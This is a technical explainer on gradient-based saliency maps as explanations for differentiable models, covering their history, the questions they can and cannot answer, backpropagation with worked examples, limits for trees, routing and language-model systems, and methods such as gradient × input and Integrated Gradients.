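# Gradient-based saliency maps as explanations for any differentiable model: scope and limits

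## What a saliency map is and what people ask of it

A saliency map is a set of scores, one for each part of the input to a machine-learning model, that shows how strongly the model's output responds to each part. For an image classifier the parts are pixels, and software usually draws the scores as a heatmap over the picture. For other models the parts may be words, laboratory measurements or the columns of a table. The same kind of object goes by many names: the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* lists sensitivity map, pixel attribution map, feature relevance and several more. (Vision scientists also use "saliency map" for a picture of where people's eyes go first, which is a different subject.)

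### Models, slopes and scores

A model, for present purposes, is a function: numbers go in and numbers come out. A grey picture of a handwritten digit, 16 pixels by 16, is a list of 256 brightness values. A classifier takes the list and returns one raw score for each class it knows, and that raw score is the class's logit. A last step usually turns logits into probabilities, by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

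$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

A saliency map for a class's logit can differ from one for its probability. Suppose an image gets a logit of 2 for "dog" and 1 for "cat", and there are no other classes. The probability of "dog" is then 73%. Either raising the dog logit by 1 or lowering the cat logit by 1 would increase it to 88%. A map for the probability therefore mixes evidence for a dog with evidence against a cat, while a map for the dog logit shows only how the pixels affect that logit.

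The model $f(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1 - x_2$ is simple enough to understand completely. Raising $x_1$ by 0.01 raises the output by 0.02, and raising $x_2$ by 0.01 lowers it by 0.01. The list of these slopes, $(2, -1)$, is the gradient. It is the same at every input, and since the model has no constant term, the two slopes are enough to calculate the output for any input. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) gives a more familiar example, a linear model that predicts salary from age and years of schooling. Each variable has one number, and a reader can understand the model from those two numbers.

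Deep neural networks have nothing like that to read, because they pass the input through many layers of operations with millions or billions of parameters, and no parameter belongs to one input alone. The individual inputs don't help much either, since a pixel means very little by itself, whereas "age" or "heart rate" means something before any modelling starts (Bau, 2024, *Salience Maps*). The gradient of a deep network also differs from input to input, as it does even for a function of two variables such as $\sin(x_1) + \cos(x_2)$. At $(0, 0)$ the function's gradient is $(1, 0)$, so only the first variable has a first-order effect there. At $(\pi/2, \pi/2)$ it is $(0, -1)$, and only the second does.

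An attribution method gives each input feature a score for its part in one output. The scores for one input make up the saliency map. The most basic attribution method, called "plain gradient" below, uses the gradient itself or its absolute value as the scores. It needs a differentiable model, meaning one whose output changes smoothly enough to have a slope at almost every input. For a neural network, one backward pass computes all the slopes at once.

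### Where the maps came from

In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) wanted to explain why a classifier gave a single input its label. Methods at the time mostly identified which features mattered across a whole dataset. For a two-class model with probability $p(x)$ for the positive class, the paper defines the explanation of an input $x_0$ as the gradient $\nabla p(x_0)$. The sign of each entry shows whether the probability goes up or down when that feature increases slightly, and the size shows how fast.

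Their main trial came from drug discovery. They trained a classifier on 2,000 chemical compounds, each described by counts of 142 molecular substructures, to predict which compounds cause mutations in DNA. They then computed the gradient for 4,512 other compounds and ranked the substructures by average gradient. Nine of the ten substructures that chemists already knew to cause mutations came out near the top. More interestingly, the gradient for one of the ten, the epoxide group, was positive in almost all the non-steroid compounds that contained it but slightly negative in almost all the steroids. Toxicologists had reported in 1983 that the epoxide group does not make steroids mutagenic. A single global ranking of features would have averaged this difference away. The agreement with known chemistry is good evidence that the model and the gradient were both right here, but it doesn't show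 how the gradient would behave on a model that had learned the chemistry wrongly.

The idea is older. *Principal Sensitivity Analysis* (2014) traces it to Zurada's sensitivity analysis, a technique for deleting unimportant inputs to a neural network, and to Kjems and colleagues, who drew the result as a "sensitivity map" in brain imaging.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, brought the gradient to large image classifiers, under the name "image-specific class saliency". They reasoned from the linear case. If the score of class $c$ for an image $I$ were $S_c(I) = w^T I + b$, the size of each weight in $w$ would give the importance of its pixel. A deep network's score is nothing like linear, but close to a given image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient:

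$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

A colour pixel has three input numbers, so they kept the largest of the three absolute slopes. They also used logits where Baehrens and colleagues had used probabilities. In a two-class logistic model, the slope of the probability equals the slope of the logit times $p(1-p)$, so at $p = 0.99$ it is about a hundredth of the logit's. Using probabilities doesn't change the ranking of the features in such a model, but it makes the map fainter as the model becomes more certain.

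Simonyan and colleagues read the map in two ways. First, they took large slopes to mark the pixels that need to change least to affect the score most, which is true by the definition of a slope. Second, they expected such pixels to lie on the object, which is a guess about what networks learn. The guess had some support. They turned their maps into bounding boxes for the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest and got an error of 46.4% with a network trained without location labels, compared with 29.9% for a winner trained with them. So the maps carried information about where objects are. But Rudner and Toner, looking at maps from the same paper, noticed that the network seemed to identify a sailboat partly by the ocean. A correct map of such a network has to highlight pixels outside the boat, which would count against it in a localisation contest.

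### Four questions

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, sum up what a user wants from these methods: "which features mattered, and by how much?" It sounds like one question. In practice people bring at least four to a map:

1. How does the output respond if this feature changes by a tiny amount?
2. How much did this feature contribute to the output the model actually gave?
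3. What change would alter the decision?
4. Does the model rely on something it should ignore?

We can answer the question about tiny changes with the gradient, because the gradient is defined by how the output responds to them. For a small step $\varepsilon$, the output changes by about $\nabla f(x) \cdot \varepsilon$, and the error of that estimate shrinks faster than the step does. The definition doesn't cover the other three questions, and using the gradient to answer them fails in a different way for each.

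A feature's slope and its contribution to the output can rank features differently, even in the linear model $2x_1 - x_2$. At the input $(1, 5)$, the output is $-3$. The slopes are 2 and $-1$, so $x_1$ ranks first by slope. Relative to the input $(0, 0)$, $x_1$ has added 2 to the output and $x_2$ has subtracted 5, so $x_2$ ranks first by contribution. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) makes the same point with $\sin(x_1) + \cos(x_2)$ at $(0, 0)$. The output is 1, all of it from the cosine term, yet the slope is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. The units also differ, since a slope is measured in units of output per unit of input and a contribution in units of output.

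The sine-and-cosine example credits each feature with the whole of its term. If we instead measured contributions from a reference input of $(0, 0)$, neither feature would contribute anything, because the input and reference are the same. A question about contribution is therefore incomplete until it specifies a reference input, usually called the baseline. A plain gradient does not use a baseline.

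In a regression problem with known effects, *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) reports that the plain gradient gave scores close to one to all three features with a linear effect, consistently across inputs. These scores match the correct slope but don't show how much each feature added to a given prediction. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) uses a function that flattens out to show that the score can even be zero for a feature that moved the output from 0 to 1. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek, Wiegand and Müller, 2017) gives the example of a photograph of a rooster partly hidden behind yellow flowers. A sensitivity map, it argues, would mark the flowers because changing those pixels to reveal more of the rooster would raise the rooster score, even though the flowers are not evidence of a rooster.

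**Changing the decision.** Suppose a lender approves a loan when $2x_1 - x_2$ is at least zero. An applicant at $(1, 5)$ is 3 short and can qualify by raising $x_1$ by 1.5 or lowering $x_2$ by 3. The gradient gives this answer directly, but only because the slopes are the same everywhere. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) uses a more realistic example, in which an applicant asks whether a higher credit score would change the predicted risk of default. The gradient gives the slope only at the current credit score, and fifty points higher the slope may be different or have the opposite sign.

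Baehrens and colleagues offered their gradients as instructions for editing an input, but in their own tests this worked for only some images. They took images of the digits 2 and 8, computed the gradient once for each image, and moved the image in equal steps along that direction. The gradients came from a smooth stand-in for their classifier, which disagreed with it on 2% of test images. Some 2s grew the missing strokes and became convincing 8s, but many other digits never reached the other class. They also noted that the gradient is zero where the model's probability peaks, so the map may give no direction for changing the inputs the model is most confident about.

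**Reliance.** Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether a model uses a watermark on an X-ray to predict disease, which they define as whether the output is sensitive to changes in that feature within some radius. As the radius shrinks towards zero, this becomes a question about tiny changes, which the gradient does answer. But an auditor wants to know what happens if the watermark disappears, which is a large change to many pixels at once, and probably cares about more than one X-ray. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a further difficulty as the difference between "where" and "what". Even when the map is bright at the watermark, it gives only a location, and people have to guess which property of that location the model picked up, such as the letters of the watermark or just a patch of high contrast.

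Bilodeau and colleagues name the two situations in which the gradient is enough for questions like these: the model is linear, or the change in question is infinitesimally small. Most people who consult a saliency map are in neither situation.

### Faithful and plausible

A saliency map can look right without being right about the model, whatever question it is used to answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes, from plausibility, how convincing people find it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not the model's prediction was correct.

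In the X-ray example, the model might predict disease from the watermark, because one clinic stamps its films and has the sickest patients, while an attribution method returns a heatmap that highlights the lungs. A radiologist would find this heatmap convincing because she would look at the lungs herself. But it misrepresents what the model relies on, and it is worse than no heatmap because it leads her to trust a classifier that will fail at another hospital.

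An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. Samek and colleagues describe a model of pneumonia risk that had learned to rate patients with asthma and heart problems as safer than healthy people, because such patients in the training data had been under strict medical supervision and fewer of them died. A faithful explanation would show that the model treats asthma as lowering the risk. Any doctor would find this absurd, and needs to see it for that reason.

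Studying the map more closely doesn't show which case applies. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness, because if they understood the model well enough to judge, they wouldn't need the explanation. *Saliency Maps* gives the example of a photograph of a dog behind a book, which an image network labelled "greyhound" with 35% probability. The plain gradient marked the dog and, oddly, some of the area around the book. Grad-CAM, a related but coarser method, marked only the book. Grad-CAM may have failed, or the network may really have used the region around the book. We can't tell which, because there is no known correct explanation to check the maps against.

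Showing that people work better with the maps doesn't establish that the maps reflect how the model works either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

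*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, defines a faithful explanation as one that identifies every image region that substantially influences the output, and no others. This is sensible, but "influences" leaves open which of the four questions the map should answer. If it means the effect of a tiny change in the input, the plain gradient is faithful by construction, so Baehrens and colleagues could say that their explanations follow the model precisely by definition. Read as contributions, the same numbers are wrong even for $2x_1 - x_2$. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation to lose some information about the model, so they propose asking how faithful a method is on a given model and task, or even on a single input, rather than whether it is faithful.

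## How one computation serves every differentiable model, and where it stops

Software computes the gradient by backpropagation, the same algorithm that trains neural networks. A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show every step.

### A worked example

The network uses ReLU, short for "rectified linear unit", a function that leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero:

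$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad f = 2h_1 - h_2$$

The slope of ReLU is 1 when its input is positive and 0 when its input is negative.

At the input $(3, 1)$ the two sums are 4 and 2. Both are positive, so $h_1 = 4$, $h_2 = 2$ and the output is $8 - 2 = 6$. This is the forward pass, and the software keeps the intermediate numbers. The backward pass then starts at the output:

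1. The slope of $f$ with respect to itself is 1.
2. Since $f = 2h_1 - h_2$, its slope is 2 with respect to $h_1$ and $-1$ with respect to $h_2$.
3. Both ReLUs received positive numbers, so their slopes are 1, and the values 2 and $-1$ carry over unchanged to the sums $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$.
4. $x_1$ appears in both sums with a plus sign, so its slope is $2 - 1 = 1$. $x_2$ appears with a plus sign in one and a minus sign in the other, so its slope is $2 + 1 = 3$.

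The gradient is $(1, 3)$. We can check the second component by raising $x_2$ to 1.01, which changes $h_1$ to 4.01, $h_2$ to 1.99, and the output to 6.03.

For the input $(1, 3)$, the sums are 4 and $-2$, so $h_2$ is zero and the output is 8. The backward pass multiplies the $-1$ for $h_2$ by a ReLU slope of 0, so only the path through $h_1$ contributes to the gradient. That path gives both inputs a slope of 2, so the gradient is $(2, 2)$.

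So $x_2$ matters three times as much as $x_1$ at one input and equally at the other, with the same weights. As long as $x_1 + x_2$ is positive, the network computes one linear function, $x_1 + 3x_2$, where $x_1$ is larger and another, $2x_1 + 2x_2$, where $x_2$ is larger. The gradient gives the slopes of the function that applies at the input and no information about the other one.

### Why the architecture doesn't matter

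Each backward step used only the slope of one operation and the number that had arrived from later in the network. By the chain rule of calculus, multiplying these local slopes along each path and adding the products gives the slope of the whole network. Software therefore needs only one rule for each basic operation, such as addition, multiplication or the exponential. A new architecture arranges the same operations differently, so it doesn't need a new method.

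The same gradient computation works for any differentiable model, including those that aren't neural networks. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) surveys automatic differentiation, the general technique of which backpropagation is a special case. Its running example is $\ln(x_1) + x_1 x_2 - \sin(x_2)$. At $(2, 5)$ the function's value is 11.652, and one backward pass gives both partial derivatives, 5.5 and 1.716.

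The technique also works on programs with loops and if-statements, which have no single formula to differentiate. The software records the operations the program carried out for this input and differentiates that record. Baydin and colleagues call the technique "blind" to control flow because it doesn't record which branch the program took or why. This makes the technique easy to apply, but it is also one of its limits.

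The backward pass used to train a network can also provide the gradients for its inputs. But training and explanation use different gradients, as *Saliency Maps* points out. Training uses the gradient of the error on a labelled example with respect to the weights. Computing a saliency map means differentiating the model's output with respect to the input while the weights stay fixed, which requires no correct label. In the chapter's code example, which uses a ready-made image network, computing the gradient map for a photograph of a cockatoo takes two lines of code.

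### What it costs

One way to estimate the slopes is to change each input number slightly, one at a time, and rerun the model. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input numbers, so one map would take 150,529 runs, including one on the unchanged image. The estimates are also inaccurate if the change is too large, because the function curves, or too small, because of the computer's rounding errors.

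Backpropagation avoids both problems. For one output number, the total computation is always less than six times that of running the function, and typically two or three times, according to a result of Griewank and Walther that Baydin and colleagues cite. This bound doesn't depend on the number of inputs. *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) credits the observation, usually called the "cheap gradient principle", to Phil Wolfe.

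Baydin and colleagues timed this on a physics formula, the Helmholtz free energy of a mixed fluid, with up to 50 input variables. They compared nudging with backpropagation and with "forward mode", which applies the same chain rule from the inputs towards the output and needs one pass per input. The times below are multiples of the time to evaluate the formula once with the same number of inputs:

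| Inputs | Nudging | Forward mode | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.34 | 1.52 |
| 8 | 6.93 | 2.66 | 2.16 |
| 22 | 17.15 | 4.54 | 2.31 |
| 50 | 28.63 | 7.69 | 1.96 |

Backpropagation is the slowest of the three methods for a single input, but for 50 inputs it is nearly fifteen times faster than nudging. Its relative running time hardly changes from 1 input to 50.

The order of multiplication determines how much computation the gradient takes. Suppose a model has $p$ inputs, two hidden layers of sizes $q$ and $r$, and $s$ outputs. Each layer's slopes form a matrix, and the gradient is the product of the three matrices. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) gives the number of multiplications as about $p(qr + rs)$ when working forwards and $s(pq + qr)$ when working backwards. With 1,000 inputs, hidden layers of 100 and one output, working forwards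 takes about 10.1 million multiplications and working backwards about 110,000.

By the same formula, the total backward computation grows with the number of outputs, so separate maps for all 1,000 classes of an image classifier take about 1,000 backward passes. Memory is also a limit. The backward pass needs intermediate values from the forward pass, such as the $-2$ that one ReLU received in the worked example, and the software must either store or recompute them. In the worst case, storage grows in proportion to the number of operations, so a computer that can run a large model may not have enough memory to differentiate it.

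### What the user has to supply

The user needs access to the model's weights. Step 2 of the worked example used the weights 2 and $-1$, so someone who could see only the output, 6, could not have carried it out.

The inputs must also be continuous, so that a slightly different value makes sense, which rules out postcodes and blood groups. Pixels qualify because a network treats brightness as an ordinary number, even though image files store it in whole steps.

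The user has to choose one output number to differentiate. For a classifier, that means picking a class and then either its logit or its probability. A model that outputs a whole image or a paragraph needs a rule for reducing that output to one number, and each rule produces a different map. The software will differentiate whatever number it gets, even one that has little to do with the user's question.

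### Models that are not image classifiers

A regression model usually returns a single number, so choosing the output to differentiate is easy, but its gradients depend on the units of its inputs. If a model predicts salary from age and years of schooling, measuring age in months instead of years divides the slope for age by twelve and may move age down the ranking, even though the model's predictions are the same. Pixels all share one unit, so this problem rarely comes up with images.

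A game-playing policy is a model that takes in the state of a game and scores the possible moves, so the gradient of one move's score is a saliency map over the screen. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made maps for policies trained by four algorithms on Atari games, and for a simulated human body that acts on vision and proprioception, the sense of where its limbs are. They mainly used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network by its own redistribution rules, and repeated their key results with plain gradients. Heatmaps of individual frames are noisy and hard to compare, so they added up each heatmap's scores over objects, such as the pixels of the paddle in Pong, and tracked the totals through training.

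They did not treat the maps as sufficient evidence of what a policy uses, so in Breakout, for instance, they also changed the colours of the bricks and measured how the policies played. They cite an earlier study by Atrey and colleagues, which found that researchers had experimentally verified only 7% of the interpretability claims in this field. The gradient also measures only how a move's score depends on the current screen. The screen itself depends on earlier moves and on the game's program, but the gradient can't capture that dependence because an ordinary Atari emulator returns no gradients.

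The output doesn't have to come from a trained predictor. Connectome Interpreter's *Modelling*, part of the documentation for a toolkit that analyses brain wiring diagrams, describes a network whose weights are measured connections between neurons, in practice those of the fruit fly. Signals travel through it one synapse at a time, and each neuron applies the function $\tanh(\mathrm{ReLU}(kx + b))$ to its summed input $x$. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a neuron can saturate. A user picks a target neuron and takes the gradient of its activity with respect to the sensory inputs or any neuron in the model.

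Connectome Interpreter's *Saliency* explains what the gradient adds to the wiring diagram. If every neuron were linear, the gradient would equal the "signed effective connectivity", the net strength of all the routes from one neuron to another, and it would be the same for every stimulus. Saturation and thresholds break that equality. With the toolkit's default values of $k = 5$ and $b = 0$, the function's slope is about 3.9 at $x = 0.1$, about 0.05 at $x = 0.6$ and zero for any negative $x$. The same connection can therefore look about eighty times weaker when its target neuron is already firing strongly. The map is correct about the model in each case, but its accuracy for a living fly depends on how good the model is, which the gradient can't be used to check.

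### Text

Language models read tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A token such as "good" can't change by a small amount, so the gradient with respect to a token is undefined. But a language model first replaces each token with a list of numbers, called its embedding, and everything after that is ordinary arithmetic, so the gradient with respect to the embedding exists.

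A small change to the embedding of "good" usually produces a vector that matches no token, so the gradient with respect to that embedding describes inputs that the model never receives in use. Swapping "good" for "bad" is a jump from one embedding to another, and the gradient at "good" may predict the effect of that jump poorly.

The embedding also has hundreds of entries or more, each with its own slope, while the reader wants one score per token. Images have a mild form of this problem, with three colour values per pixel: Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute slope, whereas the code in *Saliency Maps* averages the three absolute slopes. For text, *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) lists four common choices:

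- the mean of the slopes
- the L1 norm, which is the sum of their absolute values
- the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of their squares
- gradient times input, which multiplies each slope by the matching entry of the embedding and adds up the products

Made-up numbers show how much depends on the choice. Here are three tokens with embeddings of only two entries:

| Token | Slopes | Embedding | Mean | L1 | L2 | Gradient times input |
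|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, −3) | (1, 1) | 0 | 6 | 4.24 | 0 |
| B | (2, 2) | (1, −2) | 2 | 4 | 2.83 | −2 |
| C | (0, 3) | (1, 1) | 1.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

From highest score to lowest, the tokens rank B, C, A under the mean; A, B, C under the L1 norm; A, C, B under the L2 norm; and C, A, B under gradient times input. The model and its gradient are the same in all four cases. The mean puts A last because A's two slopes cancel. Slopes can't cancel in the norms, but the norms are never negative, so they don't show whether a token pushed the output up or down.

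This happens with real models too. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) show a film-review sentence in which the token "eastwood" gets the highest score under the L2 norm and the lowest under gradient times input. The model was BERT, a 2018 language model that was then a standard choice for classifying text. A developer checking whether the classifier relied on actors' names could find support for either answer, depending on the method.

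They also measured which way of collapsing the slopes is better for finding shortcuts. They added artificial tokens to three text datasets so that the tokens alone determined the label, and trained models on the mixture. These models classified at least 99.7% of the altered test texts correctly, while models trained on the original data got 50%, so the first group must have been using the planted tokens. A good map should therefore rank those tokens at the top.

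For BERT, the L1 and L2 norms did this well. Over nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, the share of planted tokens among the top-ranked ones was between 0.87 and 1.00, compared with 0.34 to 0.46 for the mean. Results were more mixed for the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. For single-token shortcuts, both norms scored at least 0.95 on the two film-review datasets but only 0.29 and 0.37 on a dataset of toxic comments, where the mean scored 0.59. Bastings and colleagues trained and tested each model only once, so small differences in these figures mean little, but the gap for BERT is far too large to dismiss for that reason. Another team had used the mean with BERT and located planted tokens only 12 to 13% of the time, which Bastings and colleagues attributed to that choice.

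### Where the slope is zero, missing or made up

A decision tree sorts an input through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether income is above 30,000, and returns the number stored at the end of the path. The output is constant between thresholds, so its slope is zero at almost every input and undefined at the thresholds. An applicant with an income of 29,990 gets a score of zero for income, although another 20 would change the decision. Averaging many trees, as a random forest does, doesn't help, because the average is also constant between thresholds.

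A decision tree technically meets the definition of a differentiable model, since its gradient exists almost everywhere. That gradient is correctly zero, because a tiny change to the input doesn't change the output, so the saliency map is blank for every input. One workaround is to fit a smooth model to the tree's outputs and differentiate that, much as Baehrens and colleagues did with their digit classifier, but the map then explains the smooth model.

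ReLU has no slope at exactly zero, because its graph has a corner there, but software still returns a number. The documentation of PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, gives an ordered list of rules for choosing it. PyTorch uses the true derivative where there is one. At the corner of a convex function, it uses the smallest of the slopes that fit, which is 0 for ReLU at zero.

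In the worked example, the input $(2, 2)$ is at such a corner. The software returns $(2, 2)$ as the gradient, but raising $x_1$ from there increases the output at a rate of 1, not 2. The computed gradient can also depend on how the program is written. $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $x$, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but the rule above gives it a slope of 0 at zero. *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff* (2024) shows this in PyTorch with two programs that both return the largest of four numbers. The difference between their outputs is always zero, but the computed slope of that difference is nonzero for some inputs.

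This matters little for most inputs. *On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions* (2020) proves that, for nearly all functions used in deep learning, the computed derivatives match the true ones at almost every input. The exceptions can still come up, because people do not choose inputs at random. In a network without constant terms, an all-black image puts every ReLU on its corner. The worked example is such a network. At $(0, 0)$ the software returns a gradient of $(0, 0)$, even though raising $x_1$ increases the output at a rate of 1 and raising $x_2$ increases it at a rate of 2.

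Some models use **hard routing**, in which a small router decides which of several sub-networks, or "experts", to run. Suppose a model returns $10x_2$ when $x_1$ is above 0.5 and $x_2$ otherwise. At $(0.51, 1)$ the output is 10 and the gradient is $(0, 10)$, so $x_1$ appears not to matter, yet lowering it to 0.49 reduces the output to 1. As in the earlier discussion of control flow, the software differentiates the branch that ran but not the test that selected it. In practice, the expert's output is often multiplied by the router's score, so the features that the router uses can receive some gradient, but that gradient still omits the effect of switching to a different expert.

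Attention routes information between tokens in a language model without this problem. It takes a weighted average over tokens, and the weights change smoothly with the input, so the gradient passes through them.

### How much of a language-model system one gradient covers

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one token, usually with some randomness, and that token joins the input for the next step. The gradient can run from a logit back to the embeddings of all the tokens in the input, but not through the choice of a token, because a slightly higher logit either leaves that choice unchanged or switches it to a different token. In the same way, a slightly higher income either leaves a decision tree on the same branch or moves it to another.

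Methods designed for these models work within that limit. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) explain the next token's logit at each step using gradients at the model's attention layers, then combine the maps from all the steps. They note that noise can build up over the steps.

One can also treat a finished text as fixed and differentiate the probability of the whole text. *GBC* (2026) does this for systems in which several language models pass messages to each other. To score how strongly one model's message influenced another's reply, it multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in the reply and takes the gradient of the product with respect to the message's embeddings. The paper offers four ways to reduce these gradients to a single score, taking the mean or the maximum over tokens of either the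 L1 norm or gradient times input. If a reply has 200 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, their product is less than one in a billion, and the gradients shrink with it. This doesn't change the ranking of tokens within one message, but comparing a long reply with a short one requires some rescaling.

Treating the generated text as fixed makes the gradient possible but leaves out some of the prompt's influence on the answer. A word in the prompt can affect the 300th token of an answer directly, or by changing the 10th token, which then changes everything after it. The gradient of the 300th token's logit includes only the direct effect, because it holds the first 299 tokens fixed. Combining the maps from every step doesn't restore the indirect effect, since each map also holds the earlier tokens fixed.

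Tool use adds steps that gradients can't pass through. For example, an assistant might turn a question into a search query of 20 tokens, send it to a search engine, read the results and write an answer of 300 tokens. The gradient of a single logit covers one of those 320 steps. It can show which words in the search results raised that logit, but it can't show how a differently worded question would have led to a different query and different results, because the search engine isn't differentiable. When several models run in a chain, as in *GBC*, each model needs its own gradient, and the selections made between one model and the next still have none.

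Computing gradients requires access to the model's weights. Huang and Chan used Llama and Mistral models, which anyone can download. Many commercial models are available only through an interface that accepts and returns text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few tokens, so an outside auditor can't compute their gradients, though the company that runs the model can. For an image model, the auditor can still nudge the inputs and measure the effect, although this is slow, if the interface returns precise scores. This fails if the interface returns only a label, since almost every small nudge leaves the label unchanged. Text can't be changed by small amounts, so the auditor has to delete or replace whole words and see how the answer changes.

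## How the main maps are built from the gradient, and why they disagree

The plain gradient gives slopes, but users often want contributions, a less speckled picture, or a region of the image instead of single pixels. Most well-known attribution methods start from the gradient computation and add a step to supply one of these. The added step requires a choice that the plain gradient doesn't, such as a baseline or a noise level.

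Two small functions show what the steps do. The first is $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises with slope 1 until $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the output is 1 and the gradient is 0. This is called gradient saturation. The feature has already had its full effect, so changing it slightly does not change the output. The second function is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$. At $(2, 3)$ its output is 6 and its gradient is $(3, 2)$.

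### Gradient × input

For a linear model, practitioners often multiply each coefficient by the feature's value to see what the feature added. Gradient × input does the same with slopes:

$$a_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

For $2x_1 - x_2$ at $(1, 5)$, multiplying each slope by its input value gives $(2, -5)$, the correct contributions relative to $(0, 0)$. Unlike the slope alone, this product doesn't depend on the input's unit, because a change of unit scales the slope and the value by inverse factors.

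Multiplying the gradient by the input makes the scores depend on what zero means. A feature whose value is zero gets a score of zero whatever its gradient, so a black pixel stored as 0 can never appear important. Moving the zero changes the scores. If a model's output rises by 2 for every degree Celsius, a temperature of 20 °C gets a score of 40. If the same temperature is given in kelvin and the model is adjusted to make the same predictions, the score is about 586.

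Gradient × input doesn't fix saturation, since $2 \times 0$ is still 0 in the first example. For $x_1 x_2$ it gives $(6, 6)$, which adds up to 12, although the output is 6. Each feature gets credit for the whole product because setting either one to zero would remove all of it. The scores do add up to the output for a ReLU network without constant terms, such as the two-unit network in the previous section. At $(3, 1)$ that network's gradient is $(1, 3)$, so the scores are $(3, 3)$ and the output is 6. The sum matches here because doubling every input to such a network doubles its output, while doubling both inputs to $x_1 x_2$ quadruples it.

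### Integrated Gradients

The method proposed in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* deals with saturation by looking at slopes in more than one place. The user picks a baseline $x'$, computes the gradient at many points on the straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the gradients, and multiplies by how far each feature moved:

$$a_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

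In the saturated example with a baseline of 0, the line runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average slope is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the rise in the output.

For $x_1 x_2$ at $(2, 3)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$, the points on the line from the baseline to the input are $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$, and the gradients there are $(3\alpha, 2\alpha)$. Their average is $(1.5, 1)$, and multiplying it by the change in each feature, $(2, 3)$, gives scores of $(3, 3)$. With baseline $(1, 1)$, the average gradient is $(2, 1.5)$ and the features change by 1 and 2, so the scores are $(2, 3)$. In both cases the scores add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, which is $6 - 0 = 6$ for the first baseline and $6 - 1 = 5$ for the second.

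The attributions sum to the total change in output because of the fundamental theorem of calculus, as Bau explains. At each point on the line, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum over features of slope times distance moved. Adding up that rate from start to finish gives the total change.

This argument requires a model without jumps. The hard-routing model from the previous section returns $10x_2$ when $x_1$ is above 0.5 and $x_2$ otherwise. From $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$ its output rises by 10, but Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ a score of 0 and $x_2$ a score of 5.5. The missing 4.5 is the jump at the halfway point, which the integral omits because the gradient is undefined there.

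Software replaces the integral with a sum over a finite number of points. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends between 20 and 300, though its translation model needed up to 1,000. With only five points in the saturated example (0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2), two of the five slopes are 1 and the score is 0.8. A developer can catch this error by checking whether the scores add up to the change in output. The check would also fail for the routing model, but adding more points wouldn't help.

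### What the axioms settle

The case for Integrated Gradients rests mainly on axioms, meaning properties that any good attribution method should have. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* turned to them because no experiment its authors could think of separated a bad attribution method from a bad model, or from side effects of altering the images. It claims three properties in particular:

- **Sensitivity.** If the input and baseline differ in one feature and their outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score.
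- **Implementation invariance.** Two models that return the same output for every input get the same scores, however they compute it.
- **Completeness.** The scores add up to the output minus the output at the baseline.

The plain gradient fails sensitivity in the saturated example. It satisfies implementation invariance, except in the corner cases where the computed slope depends on how the program is written. Completeness implies sensitivity, because when only one feature differs, that feature has to account for the whole change.

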